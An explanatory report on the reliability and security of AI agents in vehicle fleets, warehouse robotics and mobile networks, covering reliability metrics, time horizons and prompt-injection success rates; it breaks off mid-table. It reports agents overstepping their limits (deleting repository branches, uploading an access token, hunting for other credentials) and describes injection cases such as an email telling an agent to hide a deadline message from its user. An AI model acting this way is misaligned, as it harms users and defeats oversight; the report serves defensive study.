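# Reliability and trust requirements for AI agents in contested environments: connected vehicles, robotics and telecommunications

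## What is an agent workflow in a contested environment?

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) that repeatedly observes a situation, decides what to do, calls software tools and acts towards a goal. A workflow is a sequence of steps that completes a task. In an agent workflow, agents take some of the steps and ordinary software takes the rest. Agents already send emails, make payments and edit code on people's behalf, and engineers now propose using them in vehicle fleets, robots and telecommunications networks.

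A contested environment is one where someone may deliberately manipulate what an agent reads, the tools it uses or the other agents it works with. The operator therefore cannot assume that the agent's proposals are harmless. Before the agent runs a workflow, the operator needs to know what would stop a harmful proposal from taking effect.

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only systems whose actions leave persistent changes outside the system. That condition separates agents from chatbots, whose wrong answers do harm if somebody acts on them. An agent can act on its own wrong answer, sometimes with little or no human oversight.

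### From observation to action

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in four steps. The agent observes by taking in sensor data, system outputs or the result of its last action. It reasons about what it observed, often by writing out intermediate steps or comparing several plans. It acts by issuing a command, calling a tool or messaging another agent. It then updates its memory with what happened and repeats the cycle until a stopping condition is met.

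A tool is any outside program that the model can call, such as a database, a route planner or a payment service. The model itself produces only text, so it calls a tool by writing structured text that ordinary software, called the executor, runs. The loop makes the agent flexible but also lets errors build up, because the agent can store a misreading in memory and use it as evidence several steps later.

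In a multi-agent workflow, several agents divide the work. One may plan while another reviews, and they may share a memory. One agent's action becomes the next agent's observation, so a small error can spread from agent to agent. The agents can also lose track of who authorized a request. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) points out that Agent2Agent, a widely adopted protocol for communication between agents, does not carry identity across successive delegations. If agent A asks B for something and B asks C, then C knows that B is asking but has no reliable record of whom B is acting for.

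Every agent workflow has a point at which a model's text takes effect. A candidate output is an answer, plan or action that a model has proposed but that has not yet been accepted or executed. In *PROVISO*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the moment between proposal and execution the commitment point. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for software that sits between agents and the systems they affect, divides the process into three stages: proposal, which is reversible and untrusted; authorisation, which follows fixed rules and changes nothing; and execution, which it treats as irreversible.

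A test of an agent workflow can measure the actions the agent proposes or the actions the system carries out. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tasks in which an agent could request a protected action, such as paying an expense claim, but could not see whether the approval behind it was real. When the proof of authorisation was invalid, two of the models, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick, still requested the action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials. The payment tool checked the proof itself and carried out none of those requests. The system looks dangerous if judged by its proposals but sound if judged by the actions it carried out, although the second result follows directly from how the researchers built the check.

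Timing also matters at the commitment point, because an approval can lapse after the agent has seen it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested a check that confirms, at execution, that current authority covers the exact effect. In LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, the check blocked 28 writes across 23 runs that went through unauthorised without it. The model had no turn between the change of authority and the execution, so a more careful model would not have prevented the unauthorised writes.

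### Four sources of harmful candidates

Ordinary model errors occur without an attacker, as when an agent misreads a number, invents a fact or misjudges how far an action's effects will reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the safeguards in the company's coding agent, gives the example of an agent that assumes a shared resource exists only for testing. Badly worded requests and long conversations can also lead to errors. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes how accumulated context can shift an agent's behaviour without anyone telling it to ignore its rules.

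A candidate may instead come from instructions that an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email, a log or a sign. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works because the model receives its user's request and the outside material as one body of text, with no reliable separation between instructions and data.

Yan and colleagues distinguish an agent's trusted observations, *K*, from its external observations, *G*. *K* comes from the user and the deployment, and consists of the request, the policy and the tool descriptions. *G* is everything the agent reads while working. An action is admissible when *K* permits its operation and target, and *K* and *G* together support the remaining details. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but a line in the invoice redirects the money to account C. The amount may come from the invoice (*G*), but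 the recipient has to come from the user (*K*), so the transfer to C is inadmissible. Indirect prompt injection is content in *G* that the agent treats as if it belonged to *K*. The agent's reasoning after it reads *G* also counts as external, because the attacker's text may have shaped it. These distinctions depend on provenance, a record of where data, instructions and actions came from and what happened to them.

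An attacker can also compromise a component that the agent relies on. *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) lists the places to check as the model, memory and tools inside the agent, and the users, other agents and environment outside it. A false entry in memory can mislead every later session that retrieves it. A tool can become malicious after the operator has approved it. Lotfi and Karim report that one email package behaved correctly for fifteen releases and then began copying every outgoing message to an attacker. Another agent may pass on a forged result. The model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately added and that a particular input triggers.

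Finally, an agent can exceed its authority without an outside attacker. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third met an authentication error and started searching for other credentials instead of asking. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, meaning that the agent understands the goal but goes further towards it than its user would approve. It lists misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own, as a separate category.

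Limits on an agent's authority can also fail gradually. Lotfi and Karim describe an agent that divides a 5G network's capacity among "slices", portions the operator reserves for particular kinds of traffic. The agent lowers the priority of the public-safety slice a little at a time. Each change passes its local check, so a rule that examines one action at a time would not block any of them, but together they make the network miss a mandatory recovery deadline.

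### Why an adversary is different from a fault

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists four ways to deal with faults: prevention, tolerance, removal and forecasting. Forecasting suits a worn bearing or a corrupted bit of memory because engineers can estimate how often such faults occur, but attacks have no comparable rate.

If *L*(*x*) is the harm that follows when the agent receives input *x*, the relevant measure for random faults is the average, E[*L*(*x*)], over the inputs that the system normally meets. For an adversary, it is the maximum of *L*(*x*) over every input the adversary can supply, which can be much larger. For example, if one maintenance log in 10,000 happens to contain wording that misleads an agent, the agent goes wrong once in 10,000 logs in ordinary operation, but an attacker who discovers the wording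 can use it every time.

The attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A defence that stops 99% of attempts therefore has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. Real attackers may do better, since they learn from their failures. Chhabra and colleagues report a 50% success rate for attacks that adapted to eight defences against indirect prompt injection.

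Redundancy is also less effective when two copies of a language model read the same hostile text, because they do not fail independently. If two sensors fail independently, each with a probability of one in a thousand, both fail together with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying the probabilities in this way would underestimate how often both copies of the model fail together.

A good score on typical tasks supports a claim about faults but is little evidence about attacks. A security claim needs a threat model, which states what the attacker can and cannot reach. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, assume an adversary who can influence messages and take over named approvers, but cannot alter the true state of affairs or the software that verifies proofs. If an adversary can alter either one in practice, their guarantee no longer holds.

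### Reliability, safety, security and trust

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that NIST is revising, takes several of its definitions from international standards. A system is reliable if it can perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. It is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. It is secure if it protects confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorised access and use.

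These properties overlap, but having one does not guarantee the others. A warehouse robot that stops at every shadow may be safe but is unreliable. An agent that carries out every order correctly, including forged ones, is reliable but insecure. Avižienis and colleagues group reliability, availability, safety and integrity under dependability. In their scheme, security also includes availability and integrity, and adds confidentiality.

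Trust is a person's or component's willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whatever would justify that reliance. An operator may trust an agent because it has behaved well for a month, but this is weak evidence of trustworthiness if no one tried to attack it in that time.

Al-Refai and colleagues divide trustworthiness into five dimensions:

- Safety and constraint satisfaction: the agent's actions stay within physical, operational, legal and procedural limits, even when its goals conflict or its information is incomplete.
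- Robustness and reliability: behaviour remains acceptable when inputs are missing, late or hostile, when tools fail, and when small errors accumulate over a long task.
- Transparency and interpretability: people can inspect the agent's goals, assumptions, tool calls and changes to memory, and can test its explanations against what it did.
- Accountability and auditability: investigators can reconstruct an action afterwards and establish who or what was responsible.
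- Privacy and security: the system protects its data, models and tools against leakage, manipulation and misuse.

The paper applies these dimensions to the whole workflow rather than to the model alone. It expands the four-step loop into ten stages: perception, reasoning, planning, tool use, communication, memory update, validation, action, monitoring and audit. The assessment of each dimension covers which failure matters, which mechanism in the workflow deals with it, and what evidence supports the claim that the mechanism works. The paper rates agents that simply alternate reasoning with tool calls as strong on transparency but weak on safety, because the surrounding tools have to enforce the limits. It rates designs that keep reasoning separate from permission to act highly on both safety and accountability. These qualitative ratings are based on a reading of the literature, not on measurements.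 A high rating on one dimension also cannot make up for a low rating on another, if NIST is right that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

### Trust boundaries and operating conditions

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, so the system should check them there. In Anthropic's coding agent, for example, the model that screens actions treats only the current code repository as trusted by default, and the user has to name any other trusted service.

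Zhu and colleagues distinguish three boundaries in multi-agent workflows: who can deliver a message, who can authorise an action, and who can ask a tool to execute it. An agent can forward an approval without having the right to grant one. If any two of three designated approvers must sign, an attacker must control at least two of them to produce a false approval with valid signatures. The tool would accept that approval because a valid signature shows only who endorsed a claim, not whether the claim is true.

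The operational design domain, a term from automated-vehicle engineering, is the set of conditions under which engineers have designed a system to work and shown that it does. For a vehicle, these might include certain roads, speeds and weather. Al-Refai and colleagues draw three requirements from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard: defining the domain, detecting when the system has left it, and then falling back to safe behaviour.

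Besides physical conditions, an agent's domain should state which sources the agent may read, which tools and software versions it may use, and which other agents may give it work. A contested environment makes the detection step harder. Heavy snow shows up on a vehicle's sensors, but an attacker can send a false message when every measured condition is within bounds.

### Three example workflows

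A delivery company might use an agent to reroute vans and schedule their software updates. The agent reads traffic reports, messages from vehicles and roadside equipment, drivers' notes, diagnostic logs and suppliers' release notes. An attacker could forge a traffic report, place instructions in a driver's note or a release note, or take over one van and falsify what it transmits. Most routing mistakes waste time and fuel, and a dispatcher can correct them. The most damaging thing the agent could do is order the whole fleet, including vans on the road, to install a faulty or malicious update at once. A technician might then have to visit each van to repair it.

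The warehouse agent turns customer orders into tasks for mobile robots. Chhabra and colleagues mention robots in Amazon's warehouses that unload, sort and retrieve items in response to natural-language instructions. Such an agent may read stock records, camera images, package labels, spoken requests and status messages from the robots. An attacker could therefore influence it through a printed label or a sign within view of a camera, without access to the company's computers. An attacker could also tamper with a stock record or a robot's reported position. The worst action the agent could take is to send a heavy robot into an aisle where someone is working. An injury may follow within seconds of the candidate action, which leaves little time for review.

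A mobile operator's agent looks for faults in the radio network and changes settings such as antenna power, the rules for handing a call from one cell to the next, and the capacity of each network slice. Its inputs include alarms, performance counters, customer complaints, equipment manuals and messages from suppliers' agents. An attacker could write a complaint, interfere with radio measurements, or compromise a supplier's agent and send a plausible recommendation. The operator's agent could do the most harm with a configuration change that removes coverage across a region, including for emergency calls, and cuts the remote connection engineers would need to reverse it. A series of small changes, each within its permitted range, could cause the same outage without an attack.

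## How reliable are agents when nobody is attacking them?

Accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly, does not show whether its failures are predictable. An agent with 80% accuracy may fail on the same fifth of its tasks every time, in which case an operator can avoid assigning it those tasks. If it fails on a different fifth each day, the operator cannot do this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures reliability separately from accuracy. It covers ordinary variation and accidental faults, but not attacks.

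### Four dimensions of reliability

The team took four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where a failure can kill people. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Consistency is how far an agent behaves in the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. Its main component is outcome consistency, which for *T* tasks is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p* − 1)²

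where *p* is the share of attempts at a given task that succeed. A task that the agent solves 80% of the time scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The score is 0 for a task it solves half the time and 1 for a task it always solves. It is also 1 for a task it never solves, because the outcome never varies. The other components compare the types of action the agent takes from one attempt to the next, the order it takes them in, and the time and money it spends.

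An agent's robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that it keeps when conditions change, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when users rephrase their requests, the agent's prompt robustness is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. The team calculated the same ratio for tool faults and changes in data format, then averaged the three.

Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results:

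*P* = 1 − (1/*T*) Σ (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the agent's confidence that it has completed a task, and *y* is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 on a task it completes and 0.81 on a task it fails. Both calibration and discrimination improve the score. A calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. An agent with good discrimination gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures. An agent that rates every task at 70% and completes 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings do not help anyone choose which results to check.

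Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm follows:

*S* = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the worst violation in a task is low, medium or high.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because a good average can hide a rare disaster. They treat safety as a separate hard limit that any decline would breach. The safety score is also an average, so it has some of the same weakness. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results, one agent broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53. Its safety score is 1 − 0.06 × 0.53, or about 0.97. A warehouse operator would also need to know whether any of those violations could put a robot in a worker's path.

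### What the tests found

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 GAIA questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second came from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds, and excluded the other 24 because they contained errors.

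Each agent attempted every task five times. The team turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where possible. They also rephrased each request in five ways, made some tool calls fail, changed the format of the tools' data, and asked the agents to rate their own confidence. Another language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

The tracker gives these lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents:

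| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rephrased requests | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Safety (not in the overall score) | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a page by the software vendor causaLens, quotes yearly gains on GAIA of about 0.21 for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability. Those figures come from the first draft of the paper, whose consistency formula mistakenly gave every task a 0 unless all five attempts agreed. The team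 has since corrected the formula, and the general finding still holds.

Part of the gap between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability comes from the scales. Even weak agents score well on robustness, so the overall reliability score has less room to rise. Even allowing for this, reliability improves more slowly than accuracy. From the least to the most accurate agent on the tracker, the failure rate drops from 83% to 20%, to about a quarter, while the shortfall from perfect reliability drops from 0.31 to 0.15, to about half.

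The individual measures are more useful to an operator than the overall score. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, one of the higher results, because it keeps failing the same tasks. The most accurate agent has a discrimination score of 0.54, which means that, given one task it completed and one it failed, it would assign higher confidence to the completed task only slightly more often than chance. A mobile operator could not safely let that agent apply its high-confidence changes and send the rest to engineers.

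Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to solve a task. On τ-bench, the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds. Severe violations were rare.

The high scores for coping with tool faults deserve some caution. The test made 20% of tool calls fail at first, but in the paper's pseudocode the test software itself retries them up to three times. With the paper's retry probabilities, a fault would reach the agent in only about 2% of calls. The tests also used just two sets of tasks and one agent design for each. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be in use. The team found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file on the test machine or copies on the web, and blocked those routes before the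 final results.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider two reasons why the reliability gap might not matter. First, a sufficiently accurate agent hardly needs to fail predictably. They accept this in principle, but think that unsupervised, high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, which they do not expect agents based on language models to reach on their current path. Second, slow progress may still be fast enough, since a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They doubt that progress will stay linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. There is little data yet to support either expectation.

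### How errors compound

Small differences in per-step accuracy matter more as workflows get longer. If all *n* steps of a workflow must succeed, and each does so independently with probability *s*, the workflow succeeds with probability *s*<sup>*n*</sup>. A 50-step workflow therefore succeeds about 60% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, and about 95% of the time when each step is 99.9% reliable.

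Real steps are seldom independent. The exact calculation multiplies the chance that the first step succeeds by the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. Those later chances may be lower than the success rates measured by testing each step alone, for instance if the agent does worse as its record of the task grows. The simple formula can also underestimate reliability. Suppose that half of a delivery company's jobs are easy and never go wrong, while steps in the other half succeed 98% of the time. The average step succeeds 99% of the time, but about 68% of 50-step jobs finish correctly, because the failures are concentrated in the hard jobs.

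Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying the reliabilities of several agents without evidence that they fail independently. They cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Testing components one by one can also miss failures that arise from how they interact. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician takes the wrong action by following it, though no single component appears to have failed.

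Recovery changes the sum as well. Suppose a check notices a failed step with probability *d*, and the agent then tries once more and succeeds with probability *r*. The chance of getting through the step becomes

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d* × *r*

If *s* and *r* are both 99% and the check detects 90% of failures, each step succeeds about 99.9% of the time and a 50-step workflow about 95%. If the check detects only half of the failures, the workflow succeeds about 78% of the time. A retry helps little when the agent misreads the instruction again, and it cannot undo a step that has already done harm, such as a configuration change that cuts engineers off from the network.

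Another option is to give the model fewer steps. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2025) built a workflow that turns news into podcasts, described in *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows*. The last step, which files the finished work in a code repository, kept failing in ways they could not reproduce, because the agent chose the wrong tool or filled in the wrong details. They replaced the agent's general connection to the repository with a single dedicated function, and they recommend leaving the model out of any step that needs no language reasoning. If ordinary software reliably handled 30 of the 50 steps above, the remaining 20, at 99% each, would all succeed about 82% of the time.

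### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent is predicted to complete with a given probability. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human expert's time.

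*tdko's shortform*, a forum post, reports that METR originally estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore makes the tasks GPT-5 can handle more than five times shorter. If a single curve of the kind Epoch AI describes passes through both points, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute.

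That last figure is an extrapolation, and the curve may have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take 2 minutes and those that take 30, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in that flat range, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot.

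The 50% figures are uncertain too. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter in the forum discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* noted that the model completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours. Task length is therefore only a rough guide to which tasks an agent will fail. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a revised set of tasks but acknowledged that few of them were beyond the newest models.

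METR and Rabanser and colleagues measure different things, so their results need not conflict. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. METR counts how often an agent finishes its task, so an agent that makes mistakes and corrects them scores well. Rabanser and colleagues try to measure reliability separately from task completion, by looking at how an agent's behaviour varies and whether it can tell when it has failed.

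The Princeton tracker includes no model released after May 2026, so evidence on newer models comes from other kinds of test. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. Models also designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. An agent's record on tasks that software can mark may therefore be a poor guide to how well it makes judgements, such as whether a customer's complaint points to a network fault.

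Naam makes a similar argument from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. Four months is a short period, and Naam is arguing against forecasts of very rapid progress, but real work is closer than a benchmark to what an operator would ask of an agent.

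### How much testing a claim needs

An accuracy of 99.999% means one failure in 100,000 tasks. Supporting that claim by testing alone requires far more runs than any of these studies used.

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with *n* successes at 95% confidence, which is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. A hundred runs without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, or about 474,000 if one of them fails. At five minutes a run, 300,000 runs would take one machine nearly three years, although many machines could share the work.

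The five attempts at each of the 26 τ-bench tasks make 130 runs. Even if every run succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.3%. That figure overstates the evidence, because five attempts at one task are not independent samples of the work an agent might meet. Similarly, if failure depends mostly on the task, 300,000 runs made up of 1,000 tasks, each repeated 300 times, might provide little more evidence than 1,000 runs. With no failures, the bound would then be about 0.3%.

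Pan, Hong and Xie show how much such clustering can matter in their analysis of how often safety drivers or the vehicles themselves ended autonomous driving in Californian road tests from 2017 to 2019. The records are too old to describe today's vehicles, but the statistical problem has not changed. Waymo's rate of these events per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The events varied more from month to month than independent events would, and allowing for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the apparent improvement could no longer be distinguished from chance. The analysis also required the mileage, because a failure rate can't be calculated without a record of how much work the system did.

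Safety engineers have set numerical targets for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has one limit for safety functions that operate on demand, at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. It has another limit, in different units, for functions that operate more often or continuously.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
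|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a probability below 10⁻⁵, without a unit. That number is the lower limit of the per-demand range for SIL 4, and a function qualifies once its probability of failure per demand is below 10⁻⁴.

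Whether failures are counted per demand or per hour makes a large difference. By the 3/*n* rule, about 30,000 failure-free demands would support a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand. For a function that works continuously, showing that it meets even the upper limit of SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years of operation. The upper limit of SIL 4 would take a thousand times as long. Suppose a mobile operator's agent makes 20 configuration changes an hour and 1 in 100,000 changes fails dangerously. That is 2 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour, 20 times the upper limit of SIL 1.

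These comparisons indicate only scale. A SIL applies to a particular safety function, such as stopping a warehouse robot when someone steps in front of it, and its failure limit covers only dangerous failures of that function. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers develop the system and how it detects its own faults, so a long record without dangerous failures would not be enough to earn a SIL.

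### Why the evidence expires

A failure rate describes one system under the conditions in which it was measured. Pan and colleagues argue that anyone claiming reliability must define failure, state the operating conditions, and provide evidence from the exact configuration in use. When the operator changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow, whatever the change affects needs retesting.

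Even a small change can make an agent less reliable. Rephrasing requests without changing their meaning reduced the accuracy of the most sensitive agent in the Princeton tests by about a quarter. A new prompt could have as large an effect on an agent that has completed 300,000 runs without a failure. Replacing the model changes the component that produces every candidate output. An agent that stores lessons in memory can also change during the test and behave differently at the end than at the beginning. For systems that change themselves in lasting ways, Pan and colleagues recommend treating each update as a new version that needs its own checks.

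Conditions can also change while the system stays the same. For example, a delivery company may expand into a city with different roads, or a supplier may rename a field in its data. Test runs represent future work only if both have the same mix of tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents have no fixed mix. An attacker can change the mix deliberately.

Operators can keep gathering evidence after deployment, but it takes a long time. At 20 changes an hour, the mobile operator's agent would need 15,000 hours, or about 20 months, to make 300,000 changes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 less than five months after Claude Opus 4.5. At that pace, an operator that adopted each new model on release would have to restart the count several times in those 20 months.

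## How often do attacks on agents succeed, and can the model itself be made to resist them?

The Princeton reliability tests measured accidental failures. Attackers can cause failures deliberately through indirect prompt injection, which requires only text that the agent will read. How often this works depends on the model, how many attempts the attacker can make, and whether the attacker learns from failed attempts.

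### Why models follow instructions in data

A language model produces its next piece of text from its context, the single sequence of text it has received so far. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the context at step *t* as, in slightly simplified notation,

*H*<sub>*t*</sub> = (*s*, *u*, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

where *s* is the developer's instructions, *u* is the user's task, each *a* is something the agent did and each *o* is what its tools returned. The attacker cannot change *s* or *u*, but can write part of an *o*. That text then stays in the context for every later step.

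Ordinary software can avoid this problem. A program can send a database a command separately from the values it applies to, so the database never runs a value as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. Developers can put labels around outside text and train the model to give the user's instructions priority, but the model processes the labels as input along with everything else. Training makes it more likely to respect the labels but doesn't guarantee that it will.

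Ignoring every instruction in outside text would not work either. A mobile operator's agent may have to follow a repair procedure in a supplier's manual, and an office assistant may have to handle requests in an inbox. The agent has to judge from the text's meaning which instructions serve the user's task, and the attacker writes text to influence that judgement.

Refusal is also less useful against an injection than against a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and the model can decline the request. An agent that halts when it meets an injection prevents the harmful action but leaves the user's task unfinished, as He and colleagues point out. If a delivery company's agent stopped work whenever a driver's note looked suspicious, anyone who could write such a note could stop the deliveries.

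### A public competition

In late 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition in indirect prompt injection with several AI developers and with government institutes from the UK and the US. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, across 41 scenarios in which agents called tools, edited code or operated a computer through its screen. Some attacks succeeded against every model. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reached their goal, ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

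In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. Software checked the action and another language model graded the answer, but nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of these checks.

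The concealment requirement lowers the reported rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases, which gives its reported rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that check in only about 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it took the action roughly four times as often as its reported rate of 0.5%. Concealment matters when a person reads the agent's summary and could still reverse the action, but much less when the action sends a warehouse robot into an occupied aisle.

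Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn, because participants knew more than most real attackers would. They saw the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. However, the test lowered the success rates by limiting each attack to one turn and by counting every exploratory attempt, although participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging. An attacker who can hold a longer exchange with the agent, or who does not care about being noticed, could succeed more often.

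The team also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. With minor changes of wording, one template succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one company's model and use it against another's.

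Gray Swan held further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models resist the attacks people found in these rounds much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

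### What persistence adds

At a success rate of *p* per attempt, the number of independent attempts that gives an even chance of at least one success is

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*)

*n* is 139 at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt and 8 at a rate of 8.5%. Someone who can leave five delivery notes a day for the delivery company's agent would make 139 attempts in four weeks and eight in two days.

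Real attempts are not independent, and measurements over many attempts show how far off the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from a later test, including some for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column below shows the success rate we would expect from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent.

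| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

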